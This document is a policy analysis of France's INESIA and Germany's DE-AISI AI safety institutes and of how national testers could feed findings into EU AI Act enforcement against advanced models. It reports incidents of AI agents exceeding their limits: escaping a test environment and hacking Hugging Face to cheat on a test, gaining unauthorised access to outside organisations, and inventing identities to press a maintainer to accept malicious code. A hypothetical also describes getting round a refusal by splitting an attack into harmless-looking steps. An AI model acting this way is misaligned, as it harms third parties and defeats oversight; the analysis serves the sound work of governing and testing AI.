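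The argument for relying on existing bodies is that France already had the expertise, which takes longer to build than a new organisation. There is some good evidence for this. When several publications reported advances by AI in solving mathematical problems, ANSSI published an opinion within days on what they meant for cryptography, the mathematics that keeps communications secret. ANSSI already had cryptographers, while a new institute would have had to recruit them first, and the best ones are hard to hire on a civil servant's salary.

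LNE's 1,500 evaluations over 15 years are weaker evidence, because a large share of them must predate today's language models. Testing a speech recogniser teaches an engineer to choose fair samples and keep the test data secret, which still matters, but not how to get past a model's safeguards or how to test a model that works on its own for hours and may notice that it is being tested.

The ANSSI example is also limited because its experts were assessing results that others had published. To test an unreleased model, INESIA needs people who can work on nothing else for a week or two, have already built the tests and have enough computing power to run them properly. Borrowed experts can interpret the findings, but they cannot easily run these tests alongside their other duties.

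The objection therefore seems right about advanced models and mostly wrong about the rest of INESIA's programme. A network of established agencies may even work better than a new institute for high-risk systems under the AI Act, which change more slowly and which LNE has been testing in some form for years. For advanced models, France would need a permanent core team, perhaps a few dozen people on loan from the four members, with its own computing budget. This would not require a new legal entity, as the British example shows.

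France's earlier reluctance to create a new body for testing looks odd, because in 2026 the state set up the DIAN and, as Boero notes, a dedicated AI authority called ARIANE. It was evidently willing to found new organisations for AI, and could have given INESIA a team.

Because of INESIA's structure, the experts Germany would most like to borrow work for ANSSI, Inria or LNE, which would have to release them. Some of the necessary contacts already exist. ANSSI worked with the BSI on the risk analysis of 2025, and Inria counts the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) as its strategic partner in Germany. Much of the cooperation promised in July could use these existing contacts, with INESIA and DE-AISI setting the priorities.

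## DE-AISI, the German AI safety institute

Like INESIA, the German institute started with people who already worked for the state, in this case at the BSI, Germany's cybersecurity agency, and the Federal Network Agency (BNetzA), which regulates electricity, telecommunications, post and railways. The German government regards this as a first stage and has promised something larger. It has not yet decided on the institute's legal form or permanent location, and it has only outlined the final mandate.

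### How the institute came about

Germany was slow to act on what it had signed in Seoul. Fox and Leicht (2025), writing for the think tank KIRA, pointed out in *Warum Deutschland ein AI Security Institute braucht* that only Germany and Italy had signed the Seoul statement without joining the international network of institutes. They worried mainly that Germany would depend on the American or British institute to pass on its warnings in time. Foreign institutes would also want to know that someone in the German government could judge what they sent. The EU's AI Office could not do this job, because it has no mandate for national security. The same reasoning applies to France's INESIA, which has little reason to send a technical finding to a ministry where nobody can assess it.

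Anthropic's model Claude Mythos made the idea more urgent in 2026. Wählisch says the issue gained wider attention through a public debate about whether attackers could use Mythos against Germany's financial system. CERTAIN, a German research centre on trustworthy AI, says on its page *Does Germany need its own AI Safety Institute?* that Britain's institute was the only government body outside the United States involved in the model's release.

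On 8 June 2026 the National Security Council decided to found the institute. Chancellor Merz chairs the council, which brings together ministers and representatives of the security agencies. Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) reported that night that the institute would pool the state's capacity to analyse modern AI models and work with institutes abroad. Until then the BSI had done this work. The next day the digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said the institute would bring together "top expertise", according to dpa's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute* (2026).

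The agreement with France followed on 17 July. That same month the government told parliament that it could not yet give details of the institute's long-term legal structure, according to Pralle and colleagues. In early August a spokesperson for the digital ministry reportedly confirmed that a core of the institute was already working and was in contact with its French and British counterparts and the AI Office. Some contact with Paris therefore existed within weeks of the meeting in Brühl, though it could have been anything from a phone call to a shared test.

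The formal announcement came on 31 August. dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026) reported that the institute started work in Berlin without a photo call or much ceremony. If the spokesperson was right, the launch mostly formalised work that had been going on for several weeks.

### The virtual first phase

The government calls the first phase "virtual" because the institute relies on the existing capacity of the two agencies. The BSI covers security, meaning the protection of AI systems against attack and manipulation. The BNetzA covers safety, meaning risks that come from the systems themselves, such as unreliable results, errors and unexpected behaviour (Euro Security's *Germany establishes centre of excellence for AI security* (2026)). Ordinary German uses one word, *Sicherheit*, for both. The BSI would handle a case in which an outsider tricks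 a model into revealing confidential data, and the BNetzA one in which a model gives a made-up medical dose without any outside interference.

The division works less well for advanced models. A model's ability to break into other computers is a risk from the system itself, which would make it a safety matter, but the experts on break-ins work at the BSI. An AI agent that exploits a software flaw to escape from its test environment would concern both agencies equally. In practice they seem to share such subjects. Invest in Berlin's *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (2026) describes them as jointly examining leading models for cyber capabilities and, increasingly, for the risk that people lose control of powerful systems.

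Two ministries are also responsible, the digital ministry and the interior ministry. Bitkom's *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* (2026), a position paper from Germany's digital industry association, had called for one ministry to be clearly in charge, preferably the digital ministry, so that the institute could decide quickly. With two, a disagreement over whether to publish a finding may have to go up to both ministers, which is too slow if a developer offers access for only a week.

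The BSI brings some experience in testing AI. Its Saarbrücken site, which opened in 2021, had about 30 staff in November 2025 (Kühn, *Internationale Kooperationen bei KI zur Bewältigung gemeinsamer Aufgaben*, 2025). One of its two AI units works on AI security, and the other develops assessment methods and supports consumer protection. The BNetzA has to build up its safety work while taking on a large new job. On 11 June, three days after the National Security Council's decision, the Bundestag was due to vote on the law that makes the agency Germany's central authority for the AI Act (Bitkom, *Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt*, 2026). Both jobs need people who understand AI models, and the agency will have to choose where to put the few it can hire.

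In the second phase, the government wants the institute to cover more subjects and have more capacity. Pralle and colleagues report that it is to assess the opportunities that advanced models offer Germany as well as the risks, strengthen the country's resilience, and pass security-relevant findings to companies and civil society. Sharing these findings would help organisations such as hospitals and electricity companies protect themselves against dangers they might not otherwise know about.

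Adding opportunities to DE-AISI's remit is more doubtful, because it gives the testers a reason to look for good news, much as the economy ministry's role does at INESIA. Even Bitkom, an industry lobby that represents more than 2,300 companies, favours a narrower remit than the government does. It wants other parts of government to deal with competitiveness and data centres, so that DE-AISI can resist political capture and keep its technical reputation.

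### Staff, money and results so far

The ministries announced neither the number of posts nor a budget in August, and they had not answered a query about them by the next day, according to *Germany Launches AI Safety Institute AISI to Assess AI Risks* (2026), an article on Fame Systems' website. The only figures available are therefore what others have asked for. Fox and Leicht used Britain's spending, which they estimate at €60 million a year, as the benchmark. Bitkom wants at least €100 million for the first two years and at least €75 million a year after that. It would release the money in stages, and only as the institute hires excellent people. This condition is sensible because a new body with a large budget and few experts tends to spend the money on consultants.

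The accounts of the launch mention no director either. On 23 September a panel in Berlin discussed how to build the institute (AI & Data Summit's *Building a German AI Security Institute* (2026)). The German speakers were Daniela Brönstrup, vice-president of the BNetzA, and Luise Kranich, who heads the BSI's department for technology strategy, joined by a deputy director from the British institute. Each agency apparently still represented its own part of the German institute.

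Bitkom thinks a government should first find a technical head with a top international reputation, who then attracts a founding team, because leading researchers choose a workplace largely for the colleagues. Britain hired its first group of well-known experts within eleven weeks, and the prime minister helped to recruit them. Germany set up the organisational structure first, which was quicker and cheaper but leaves the hardest part, recruiting the experts, for later.

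As of early December 2026, DE-AISI does not seem to have published any model evaluations. Three months is too short to fault it for this, especially as INESIA took almost two years. But France cannot yet judge from published work how well its German partner tests models.

### A tester inside two regulators

The government has said that DE-AISI is not a regulator. The BSI has said that the institute will not carry out market surveillance, which means checking whether AI products comply with the law. But the two agencies at its core have powers over companies, the BNetzA under the AI Act and the BSI in information security.

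Pralle and colleagues explain why this could put developers off. Suppose a company shows DE-AISI an unreleased model and the testers find a weakness. The BNetzA cannot punish the provider of a general-purpose model for breaking the rules on such models, but it can ask the European Commission to act where this would help it supervise AI products in Germany. The company might then face an official investigation because of something it had shown voluntarily. To prevent this, Pralle and colleagues suggest that DE-AISI might give the two agencies only general findings on the risks of advanced AI, with no confidential details about individual developers.

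This is hard to do while the institute consists of the two agencies. An official at the BNetzA who has seen a model fail will still know about it when a colleague opens a case. The agencies could set up separate teams with separate files and forbid them to discuss named companies, but outsiders could not check whether the teams complied. German law also brings the agencies closer together. In a statement to the Bundestag in March, the BSI (2026) welcomed the close link that the draft law created between its technical expertise and the BNetzA's market surveillance.

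At least one major developer, OpenAI, does not seem worried. It registered the founding of a German institute as one of its lobbying aims on 5 August 2026, according to *Errichtung eines KI-Sicherheitsinstituts* (2026), an entry in the Bundestag's lobbying register (Lobbyregister). By then the role of the two agencies had been public for about two months. However, supporting an institute in principle commits a company to very little, and OpenAI did not promise in the entry to let DE-AISI test anything.

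Wählisch worries about the opposite danger, that DE-AISI will find a serious problem and no one will act on it. The government has not decided which authority could demand a correction, when the BSI, the BNetzA or the AI Office must be involved, or when the public should be told. Without a clear procedure, Wählisch warns, impressive research could lead to "zero changes". A strict separation would make this worse. If DE-AISI could pass on only general findings, it could tell the BSI that some models help attackers hack into hospitals, but not which models.

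The two concerns conflict less than they seem to, because many tests do not require a developer's cooperation. Anyone can test a model that is already on the market, and DE-AISI could share those results with every authority that can use them. Confidentiality matters for unreleased models and internal information. The government could promise to keep those details from regulators unless testers find an immediate danger to life or critical infrastructure, and could tell developers about this exception before they share anything. Some companies might still refuse to take part.

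Closeness to the BSI would also help DE-AISI keep its tests secure, an advantage that the debate about trust tends to leave out. In July 2026, AI agents that the British institute was testing took unauthorised actions on the live internet. One tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and invented identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The testers had deliberately given the agent internet access and were not actively monitoring it. They discovered the behaviour themselves and made it public. Wählisch concludes that DE-AISI needs strict limits on outside access, constant monitoring and an independent review of serious incidents. The BSI's specialists know how to isolate a network, and without them a new institute would have to hire such people before running its first risky test.

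### Cybersecurity alone, or more

The National Security Council seems to have thought mainly of cybersecurity. Pralle and colleagues read its decision this way, and The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute* also gives the effect of advanced models on German cybersecurity as the goal. Starting there is practical because the BSI knows the subject, the danger is already present, and the results are fairly easy to check, since an attack on a test network either works or fails.

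But nearly all of the published proposals go beyond cybersecurity. Bitkom adds mass manipulation, the misuse of AI to develop weapons of mass destruction, and loss of control, meaning that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot reliably stop it. Pralle and colleagues describe a similar range in the proposals they reviewed, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks to loss of control. A model that is mediocre at hacking can still give useful help to someone who wants to grow a pathogen, so reassuring results in cyber tests are no evidence about the other dangers.

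Pralle and colleagues would also include some models that are not general-purpose, such as genome language models. These learn from DNA sequences much as a chatbot learns from text, and could help to design a dangerous pathogen. DE-AISI might miss such a model if it could examine only those that the AI Act classes as carrying systemic risk. Pralle and colleagues also warn that defining advanced AI too broadly would overstretch the institute.

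By the end of August, the government's public statements went beyond cybersecurity. Fame Systems reported that the digital ministry, when it announced the launch, cited recent safety incidents and increasingly concrete risks of loss of control. The accounts of the announcement do not mention biological or chemical weapons, and neither the BSI nor the BNetzA is an obvious choice to work on them. Germany has specialists, for example at the Robert Koch Institute, its public health institute, which has a centre for biological threats in Berlin, but DE-AISI would have to bring them in.

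Like DE-AISI, the members of INESIA, its French counterpart, are strong in cybersecurity and weak in biology. If neither side changes, the two institutes will be able to check each other's work on hacking, but both will depend on what Britain or the United States tells them about biological weapons.

A group of researchers from the AI research centre DFKI, the CISPA centre for information security and the universities of Oxford and Freiburg wants an institute with a much wider remit. According to Wählisch, it would extend to privacy, ethics, human oversight, and the use of AI in employment, health care, public services and law enforcement. Kevin Baum, one of the group, calls for "a roof with interfaces" to developers, German industry, standard-setters, science and the authorities, rather than "another centre" that adds to fragmentation (CERTAIN). Bitkom replies, in effect, that other bodies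 already deal with labour law, consumer protection, data protection and ethics.

Bitkom has an interest in this, since its members would prefer fewer bodies looking into how they use AI, but it is probably right. Data protection authorities can already examine a hiring system. Few people in Germany can test whether an advanced model would help someone build a weapon or would evade its operators' control, so a small institute should concentrate on that. The researchers' concern about fragmentation is still fair, and dividing the institute between two agencies and two ministries is not an ideal way to address it.

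Pralle and colleagues argue that a developer deciding whether to grant early access needs to know whether the institute is a scientific partner or may later move into regulation. The government has made that harder to tell by promising a wider mandate without fully specifying its limits.

### Civil-service pay or a state-owned company

Companies that build advanced models also hire people who can test them, and pay far more than a German ministry. The payroll company Rise, which Pralle and colleagues cite, found that pay for specialists in AI safety and alignment had risen by 45% since 2023. More money alone would not solve this for DE-AISI, because a German rule, the *Besserstellungsverbot*, bars federally funded bodies from paying their staff more than comparable federal employees.

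Pralle and colleagues, Bitkom and KIRA all favour a GmbH (limited liability company) owned by the federal government. Their example is SPRIND, the federal agency that funds high-risk inventions. It is a GmbH and has had its own law since 2023. Two provisions of that law would be useful to DE-AISI. SPRIND may pay above the usual limit where there are compelling reasons, without asking a ministry about each hire. It may also carry 30% of its yearly federal funding into later years and move it between approved purposes, which would help an institute whose tests can go out of date in months.

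These freedoms come from the SPRIND law, so a company without such a law would not have them. In Bitkom's view, founding a GmbH takes only a cabinet decision, but the exemption on pay and access to classified material each need an act of parliament. Bitkom expects that access only in the medium term. KIRA takes nearly the same position in the Lobbyregister's *AI Security Institute* (2025), with a GmbH, an exemption on pay and, later, access to secrets.

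The delay in access to classified information is a serious weakness. A GmbH that opened without this access could hire better engineers but could not have them work on the questions that only a state can ask. The BSI, as a federal security authority, already works with classified material. Higher pay could also cause resentment if DE-AISI's staff earned much more than the BSI experts beside them, on whom they would still rely.

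A company would not be independent of politics either. As sole shareholder, the government would appoint the executive director and could issue instructions. Pralle and colleagues see this as an advantage because it preserves democratic control, while Wählisch is more concerned about interference. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the American AI Safety Institute and gave more weight to national security, innovation and competitiveness in its mission. Stable funding and the freedom to publish inconvenient findings would give DE-AISI some protection from a similar change. The law establishing the GmbH could guarantee both, but the proposals focus on pay and speed.

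The case for a GmbH is good overall, as long as parliament passes the pay exemption and the access to secrets together with it. Pralle and colleagues leave open whether a public authority could have the same freedoms, and the government should find out before it spends a year founding a company. The legal form was still undecided when their report was last updated in mid-October 2026.

### Berlin or somewhere else

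The institute is in Berlin for the first phase, mainly to be close to the federal government. Pralle and colleagues think Berlin is also the right location for the second phase, because the testers will often have to brief several ministries at short notice, sometimes on classified matters. The government gave similar reasons when it moved the headquarters of its foreign intelligence service to Berlin from Pullach, near Munich. Berlin also has many AI companies and may be the easiest German city in which to recruit people from abroad.

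Other cities also want the institute. Bavaria campaigned for Munich, and members of the Bundestag supported Darmstadt and Dresden. The Saarland made the most determined bid, for Saarbrücken. Its premier, Anke Rehlinger, offered financial help, which could include paying the institute's rent for a time. The city has a university strong in computer science, the DFKI, CISPA and two Max Planck institutes, and both the BSI and the BNetzA have branch offices there. Germany has long spread its federal institutions around the country, and the Saarland presents the bid as part of its change into a technology region. After the decision for Berlin, the Saarland's economy minister regretted that the federal government had not settled the whole matter at once and said the state would try again.

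Pralle and colleagues accept regional development as a legitimate aim but separate it from the question of where DE-AISI would work best. The Saarland also has a practical argument, because some of the BSI's AI specialists already work in Saarbrücken and may not want to move. The city would also be more convenient than Berlin for cooperation with INESIA, since it lies on the French border, about two hours from Paris by train, and the DFKI is already Inria's partner. But the institute's main job is to advise the government in Berlin, and French and German testers can share most of their methods without meeting. A head office in Berlin with a technical team in Saarbrücken would keep the BSI's people and probably satisfy the Saarland, but it would divide a small institute once more.

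## Who enforces the AI Act against advanced models, and where national evaluators fit in

A finding by either institute has legal consequences for the developer of an advanced model only if it reaches the European Commission and the Commission decides to use its powers under the AI Act, which it does mainly through its AI Office. This is true wherever DE-AISI has its permanent seat.

### Models for Brussels, products for the member states

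The AI Act treats models and systems separately. A model is the trained core, and a system is a product built around it, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. General-purpose AI models can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. National authorities enforce most of the rules on systems, while the Commission alone supervises and enforces the rules on general-purpose models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Nearly all the models that INESIA and DE-AISI would want to test together are general-purpose models.

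The national regulators that check AI systems are called market surveillance authorities. In Germany, their legal basis is the AI Market Surveillance and Innovation Promotion Act (KI-MIG), according to Pralle and colleagues. The BNetzA has the central role, and the government's draft left medical devices and other already regulated products with their existing regulators. In September 2025, the French government proposed dividing the work among many existing authorities, coordinated by the consumer protection directorate (DGCCRF). ANSSI and PEReN, two of INESIA's members, were to provide these authorities with technical expertise, which would put French evaluators nearly as close to market surveillance as German ones.

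Other countries have been slow to organise themselves. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to tell the Commission which authority would serve as their single contact point, but only eight had done so by March 2026, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the digital omnibus, has been in force since 27 July 2026. Under it, the AI Office alone now also supervises most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with exceptions such as AI in critical infrastructure. The AI Office therefore supervises a chatbot that OpenAI builds on an OpenAI model, while the German authorities still supervise a German firm's hiring tool built on the same model.

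The omnibus also postponed the rules on high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. INESIA was meant to supply test methods for these rules, so it now has more time to do so. National authorities have less to enforce until the rules apply.

### What the providers of models have to do

The duties apply to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based. They took effect on 2 August 2025, but providers of models released before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that runs an online guide to the Act, lists four basic duties. A provider must keep technical documentation of the model, give companies that build on it the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training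 content. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence have only the last two duties, unless the model carries systemic risk.

Providers of models with systemic risk must also test the models, assess and reduce the risks, record and report serious incidents, and protect the models adequately against cyberattacks. These duties apply even to models released under an open licence.

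The Act presumes that a model belongs in this stricter class once its training has taken more than 10^25 computing operations. The usual estimate is six operations for each parameter and each token, a token being a word or a piece of one. About two of the six go into the model's prediction and about four into correcting the parameters afterwards. For a model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, this gives

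6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 operations,

which is nearly twice the threshold. The provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. Developers choose the size of a model and the amount of data before training starts, so they often know well in advance.

The threshold is easy to apply, but it measures the computation used to train a model, not how dangerous the model is. A model with half as many parameters and the same data would need 9 × 10^24 operations and stay just below the threshold, even if better training methods made it more capable than the larger one. The Commission can therefore also decide to place a model in the stricter class based on factors such as the size of the dataset and the number of registered users, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*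 (2026). A state institute could help with this decision by testing directly what a small model can do.

Providers can show that they meet their duties by following the voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission says most of the relevant providers have signed. The Commission has said that it will focus on checking whether providers that follow the code keep to it, and that these providers can expect greater trust. The Future of Life Institute concludes that outsiders who can point out failures may therefore become more important. INESIA and DE-AISI could fill this role, as they can test whether a safeguard described in a company's documents works.

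### From a letter to a fine

The Commission's powers over model providers began to apply on 2 August 2026, a year after the providers' duties did. The Commission can start by requesting documents or other information under Article 91. The provider has to respond, and it risks a fine if its reply is wrong, incomplete or misleading.

If the information is not enough to judge whether the provider complies, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. If the model poses systemic risk, the AI Office can also evaluate it to investigate a danger at EU level, without first finding that information inadequate. *Article 92* of the AI Act requires the AI Office to consult the AI Board, made up of member state representatives, before an evaluation. The AI Office may begin with a "structured dialogue", in which it asks the provider about internal tests and safeguards. The Commission can then request access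 to the model and appoint independent experts to test the model on its behalf.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which contains the detailed rules for evaluations and fines, allows this access to include the source code, the model's weights (its trained parameters), the computers that host it, and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission may also require the provider to switch off logging, so that the company can't see the testers' questions and train its next model on them. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

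After an evaluation, the Commission can request under Article 93 that a provider comply with its duties, or that it restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. It can also request that the provider reduce a risk if the evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk in the EU. In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before an investigation ends, such as keeping the model off the market. It can do this if there is a risk of serious damage, for example to health, and it finds at first sight that the provider has broken the Act.

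Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider for breaking the model rules, failing to answer a request properly, refusing access or ignoring a requested measure. For any of these fines, it has to show that the provider acted "intentionally or negligently", in the words of the Future of Life Institute's *Article 101*. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. The €15 million maximum applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

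Before imposing a fine, the Commission sends the company its preliminary findings and gives it at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose the fine. Each request for information in the case restarts this period, up to a limit of ten years, which a court case can extend. Fines are therefore slow compared with the pace at which new models appear. The power to demand access is probably more useful in the short run, because the Commission can fine a provider just for refusing, and a refusal is much easier to prove than a badly managed risk.

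### How the AI Office has used its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers in the EU, describes a change from the very cooperative supervision of the year before. The letters were titled "Simple request for information". Under the omnibus, the maker of an AI system need not answer a "simple request", but model providers must respond to a request under Article 91. The AI Office also asked providers of models with systemic risk about their extra duties.

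On 1 September the Commission confirmed that it had written to more than 30 providers, some about safety and some about copyright and transparency, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), an article on the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web.

The requests about safety followed two incidents that summer. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment, exploited a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, and hacked into the model-hosting company Hugging Face. They did this to cheat on the test they were taking. A recent Anthropic model also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The European Parliament's rapporteur on the AI Act, Brando Benifei, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI case from "a corporate blog post" and called on the AI Office to use its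 powers more actively.

At a press briefing on 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases, as quoted in Cornelißen (2026), *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, disclosed that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about security, external evaluation and monitoring how people use their models. The office had found that the documents the companies provided voluntarily were insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

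Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents. One likely difficulty is that the Act's duties depend on placing a model on the EU market, while the OpenAI models did the damage during an internal test. If the companies are right that this is a gap, the Commission has little power over the stage at which developers first discover what a model can do. By early December 2026, no fine, recall or formal evaluation under Article 92 seems to have become public. The AI Office has used its mildest powers widely and quickly, but has not yet visibly used those that require testers.

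### The AI Office's own testers

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), or about one for each provider that received a letter. Britain's AI Security Institute is much larger and, unlike the AI Office, does not have to write legal decisions that will stand up in court. The AI Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, and opened reporting channels for whistleblowers, the public and companies that build on other companies' models.

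The omnibus entitles the AI Office to "adequate resources", but only within the normal EU budget procedure. The lawmakers said in the preamble that these resources should include enough permanent staff with technical expertise. Neither passage guarantees a specific number of posts.

The Commission also buys expertise. In 2025 it invited bids for technical assistance on AI safety worth about €9 million, including work on biological and chemical weapons, offensive cyber skills and loss of control. Contractors can build tests much faster than the Commission can recruit officials. With their help, the AI Office may not need everything INESIA and DE-AISI can offer. The tender already covers cybersecurity, the main strength of both bodies. A national partner with access to secret knowledge would add more in biology.

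The AI Office can also draw on the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise it and can alert it to risks. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026. They have experience in advanced AI, engineering and technical auditing, among other fields, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026). They serve for two years, mostly alongside other jobs, and can help develop test methods. But the panel has no staff of engineers to run a long test.

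### From a French or German finding to the AI Office

Suppose that in early 2027 DE-AISI tests an advanced model that anyone can buy access to. The model refuses a request to break into a hospital's computers, but when the testers split the request into twelve harmless-looking steps, it carries out the whole attack on a practice network. INESIA repeats the test and gets the same result. The institutes now want the AI Office to act, and there are several ways to make that happen.

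| Route | Who can open it | Main condition | Time limit for a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal exchange | INESIA or DE-AISI | None | None |
| Alert from the scientific panel | The panel | A majority of all members | Two weeks |
| Evaluation by an appointed expert | The Commission | Independence from AI providers | None |
| National request about a model | A market surveillance authority | The authority needs it for its own tasks | None |
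| National request about a provider's own AI system | A market surveillance authority | Good reasons to suspect an infringement | Four months |

**Informal exchange.** The quickest route is for the two institutes to call the AI Office, with which DE-AISI is already in contact, and send it their results. In this example the testers bought ordinary access, so no confidentiality agreement prevents them from sharing, but Germany might classify the twelve steps, which are dangerous in themselves. If the developer had shown them an unreleased model in confidence, they could pass on only what national law and their agreement with the company allowed.

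The AI Office does not have to reply, but it can use the results as a reason to evaluate the model itself, since Article 92 mentions an alert from the panel as a typical reason for an evaluation, not a required one. The French and German representatives could also argue for an evaluation when the office consults the AI Board.

If the Commission opens proceedings to fine a company, the company has a right to see the evidence, which may include documents from the institutes. Anyone who voluntarily supplies documents for the proceedings agrees that the Commission may disclose them under the rules on access to the file. The full versions normally go only to named outside lawyers and technical experts, who may not pass them to the company. Confidential documents from the member states' "competent authorities" have stronger protection, except where the Commission needs them to prove an infringement.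 The BNetzA is presumably such an authority, but it is unclear whether INESIA or DE-AISI is one. An institute that wants to keep its test questions secret would do better to describe the weakness first and agree on how the questions will be handled before sending them.

INESIA and DE-AISI cannot issue an alert themselves. They would have to persuade the scientific panel that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, and at least 31 of the panel's 60 members would have to vote for the alert. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), no country may have more than three nationals on the panel, so France and Germany together have at most six. An INESIA researcher could probably be a member, because the rules exclude people with ties to AI providers but not those who work for a public institute. That researcher could not vote on INESIA's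 instructions, because members sit in a personal capacity.

An alert is useful because the AI Office then has to decide within two weeks whether to use its powers. The two weeks begin only when the alert is complete, and the office can ask for more information first. The panel can also help where the institutes lack evidence. With the support of 20 members, its rapporteur can ask the Commission to request documents from the provider, such as records of whether the company's own testers had tried dividing a request into steps. Only the rapporteur and the appointed contributors may see the reply, so they could not show it to DE-AISI even if DE-AISI had found the weakness.

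The panel can also hold a hearing if at least three members ask for one. The Commission publishes the conclusions, so hearings are better suited to discussing test methods than working instructions for attacking hospitals.

The Commission can also appoint national testers as outside experts for its own evaluation. It normally selects such experts through public procurement or an open call, and it may keep a standing list from the call. It can appoint members of the scientific panel directly. The rules seem to allow organisations as well as individuals, since the Commission has to consider an expert's ownership, management and staff. INESIA has no legal personality, so Inria or LNE would have to apply instead. In Germany, the BSI or the BNetzA would have to apply, at least until DE-AISI has a legal form.

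Evaluators could have difficulty with the independence test. The Commission must consider any contracts between the expert and an AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. LNE sells tests to companies, and an institute that signs an access agreement with a developer also has a contract with it. An institute that secures more voluntary access will therefore have more contracts to explain. These contracts do not automatically disqualify an expert, but the provider can object to the choice, and a company under investigation has good reason to do so.

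An appointed expert gets the deep access that only the Commission can demand, and must keep what it learns confidential. If appointed, INESIA's testers could see the model's weights and find out why the twelve steps work, but they could not simply report this to Berlin under the July agreement. The omnibus expressly allows the AI Office to borrow investigators from member states' authorities for AI systems, but it contains no similar provision for models. This is a pity, because the office needs testers most for models.

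DE-AISI could give the finding to the BNetzA, a national authority, which is easy as long as some of the institute's staff are BNetzA staff. The BNetzA can ask the Commission to use its powers over a model, but only where this is necessary and proportionate for the BNetzA's own work. That condition fits a case where a German company's product behaves badly because of the model inside it, but it fits the hospital example poorly because the danger there comes from a criminal using the model, not from a faulty product on the German market.

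If the testers reached the model through its developer's own chatbot, the BNetzA could try the separate procedure for AI systems. It would have to name the provider, describe the facts and identify the rule the provider had probably broken. The AI Office would then have up to four months to say whether it would act. That may be acceptable for a misleading label, but it is far too long for a method of attacking hospitals that others could discover at any time.

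In France, the relevant market surveillance authority would make the request, with the same limits. French and German authorities can also ask the scientific panel for help with their own investigations, and the AI Office has two weeks to decide on each request. This would help somewhat in checking products, but it gives the authorities no power over the model.

If the two institutes make a serious finding about an advanced model, they would therefore do best to tell the AI Office informally at once and, if it hesitates, approach members of the panel. The formal route through the national authorities is the least suitable, although those authorities are the only national bodies with powers under the Act.

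### Would the cooperation strengthen enforcement?

The best argument that it would is that the Commission has few staff relative to its powers. The AI Office can demand a model's weights but has 36 people to examine the models of more than 30 providers. INESIA and DE-AISI can draw on cybersecurity experts who deal with real attacks, and some of these experts can work with information that governments would hesitate to send to Brussels. Providers would also find it harder to dismiss a weakness as a testing error if two institutes had found it independently. Reliable tips from the institutes would help the AI Office decide which models to examine first.

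The Commission can require a provider to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation under Article 92, so a tip based on a test that DE-AISI ran on its own would not be enough, however good the test was. To fine a provider, the Commission must prove an infringement, and a dangerous ability is not an infringement in itself. In the hospital example, the Commission would have to show that the provider had failed to assess the risk properly or to take adequate measures against it. The institutes could prove that the twelve steps work, but evidence of what the company knew about them and what it did would have to come from documents that only the Commission can demand.

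Work could also be duplicated, with a developer receiving similar questions about cyberattacks from the AI Office, INESIA, DE-AISI and the British institute. Repeating an important test is useful, but having three small teams each build the same practice network wastes scarce engineers. According to Pralle and colleagues, the German government says that DE-AISI should complement the AI Act's institutions and not duplicate them. Nobody has yet said publicly how France, Germany and the AI Office would divide the work. A sensible division would leave compliance to the AI Office and have the national institutes concentrate on tests that depend on secrets or on knowledge of national infrastructure, where the Commission's contractors could hardly replace them.

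The concern that companies will share less with bodies close to regulators is weaker in the EU than in Britain, at least for models on the market. A developer that refuses to show such a model to DE-AISI may still have to show it to the Commission, so it gains less by refusing. OpenAI and Anthropic received formal requests even though they had provided documents voluntarily. Lawyers will disagree about whether this means a company should volunteer as little as possible or that it should have volunteered more.

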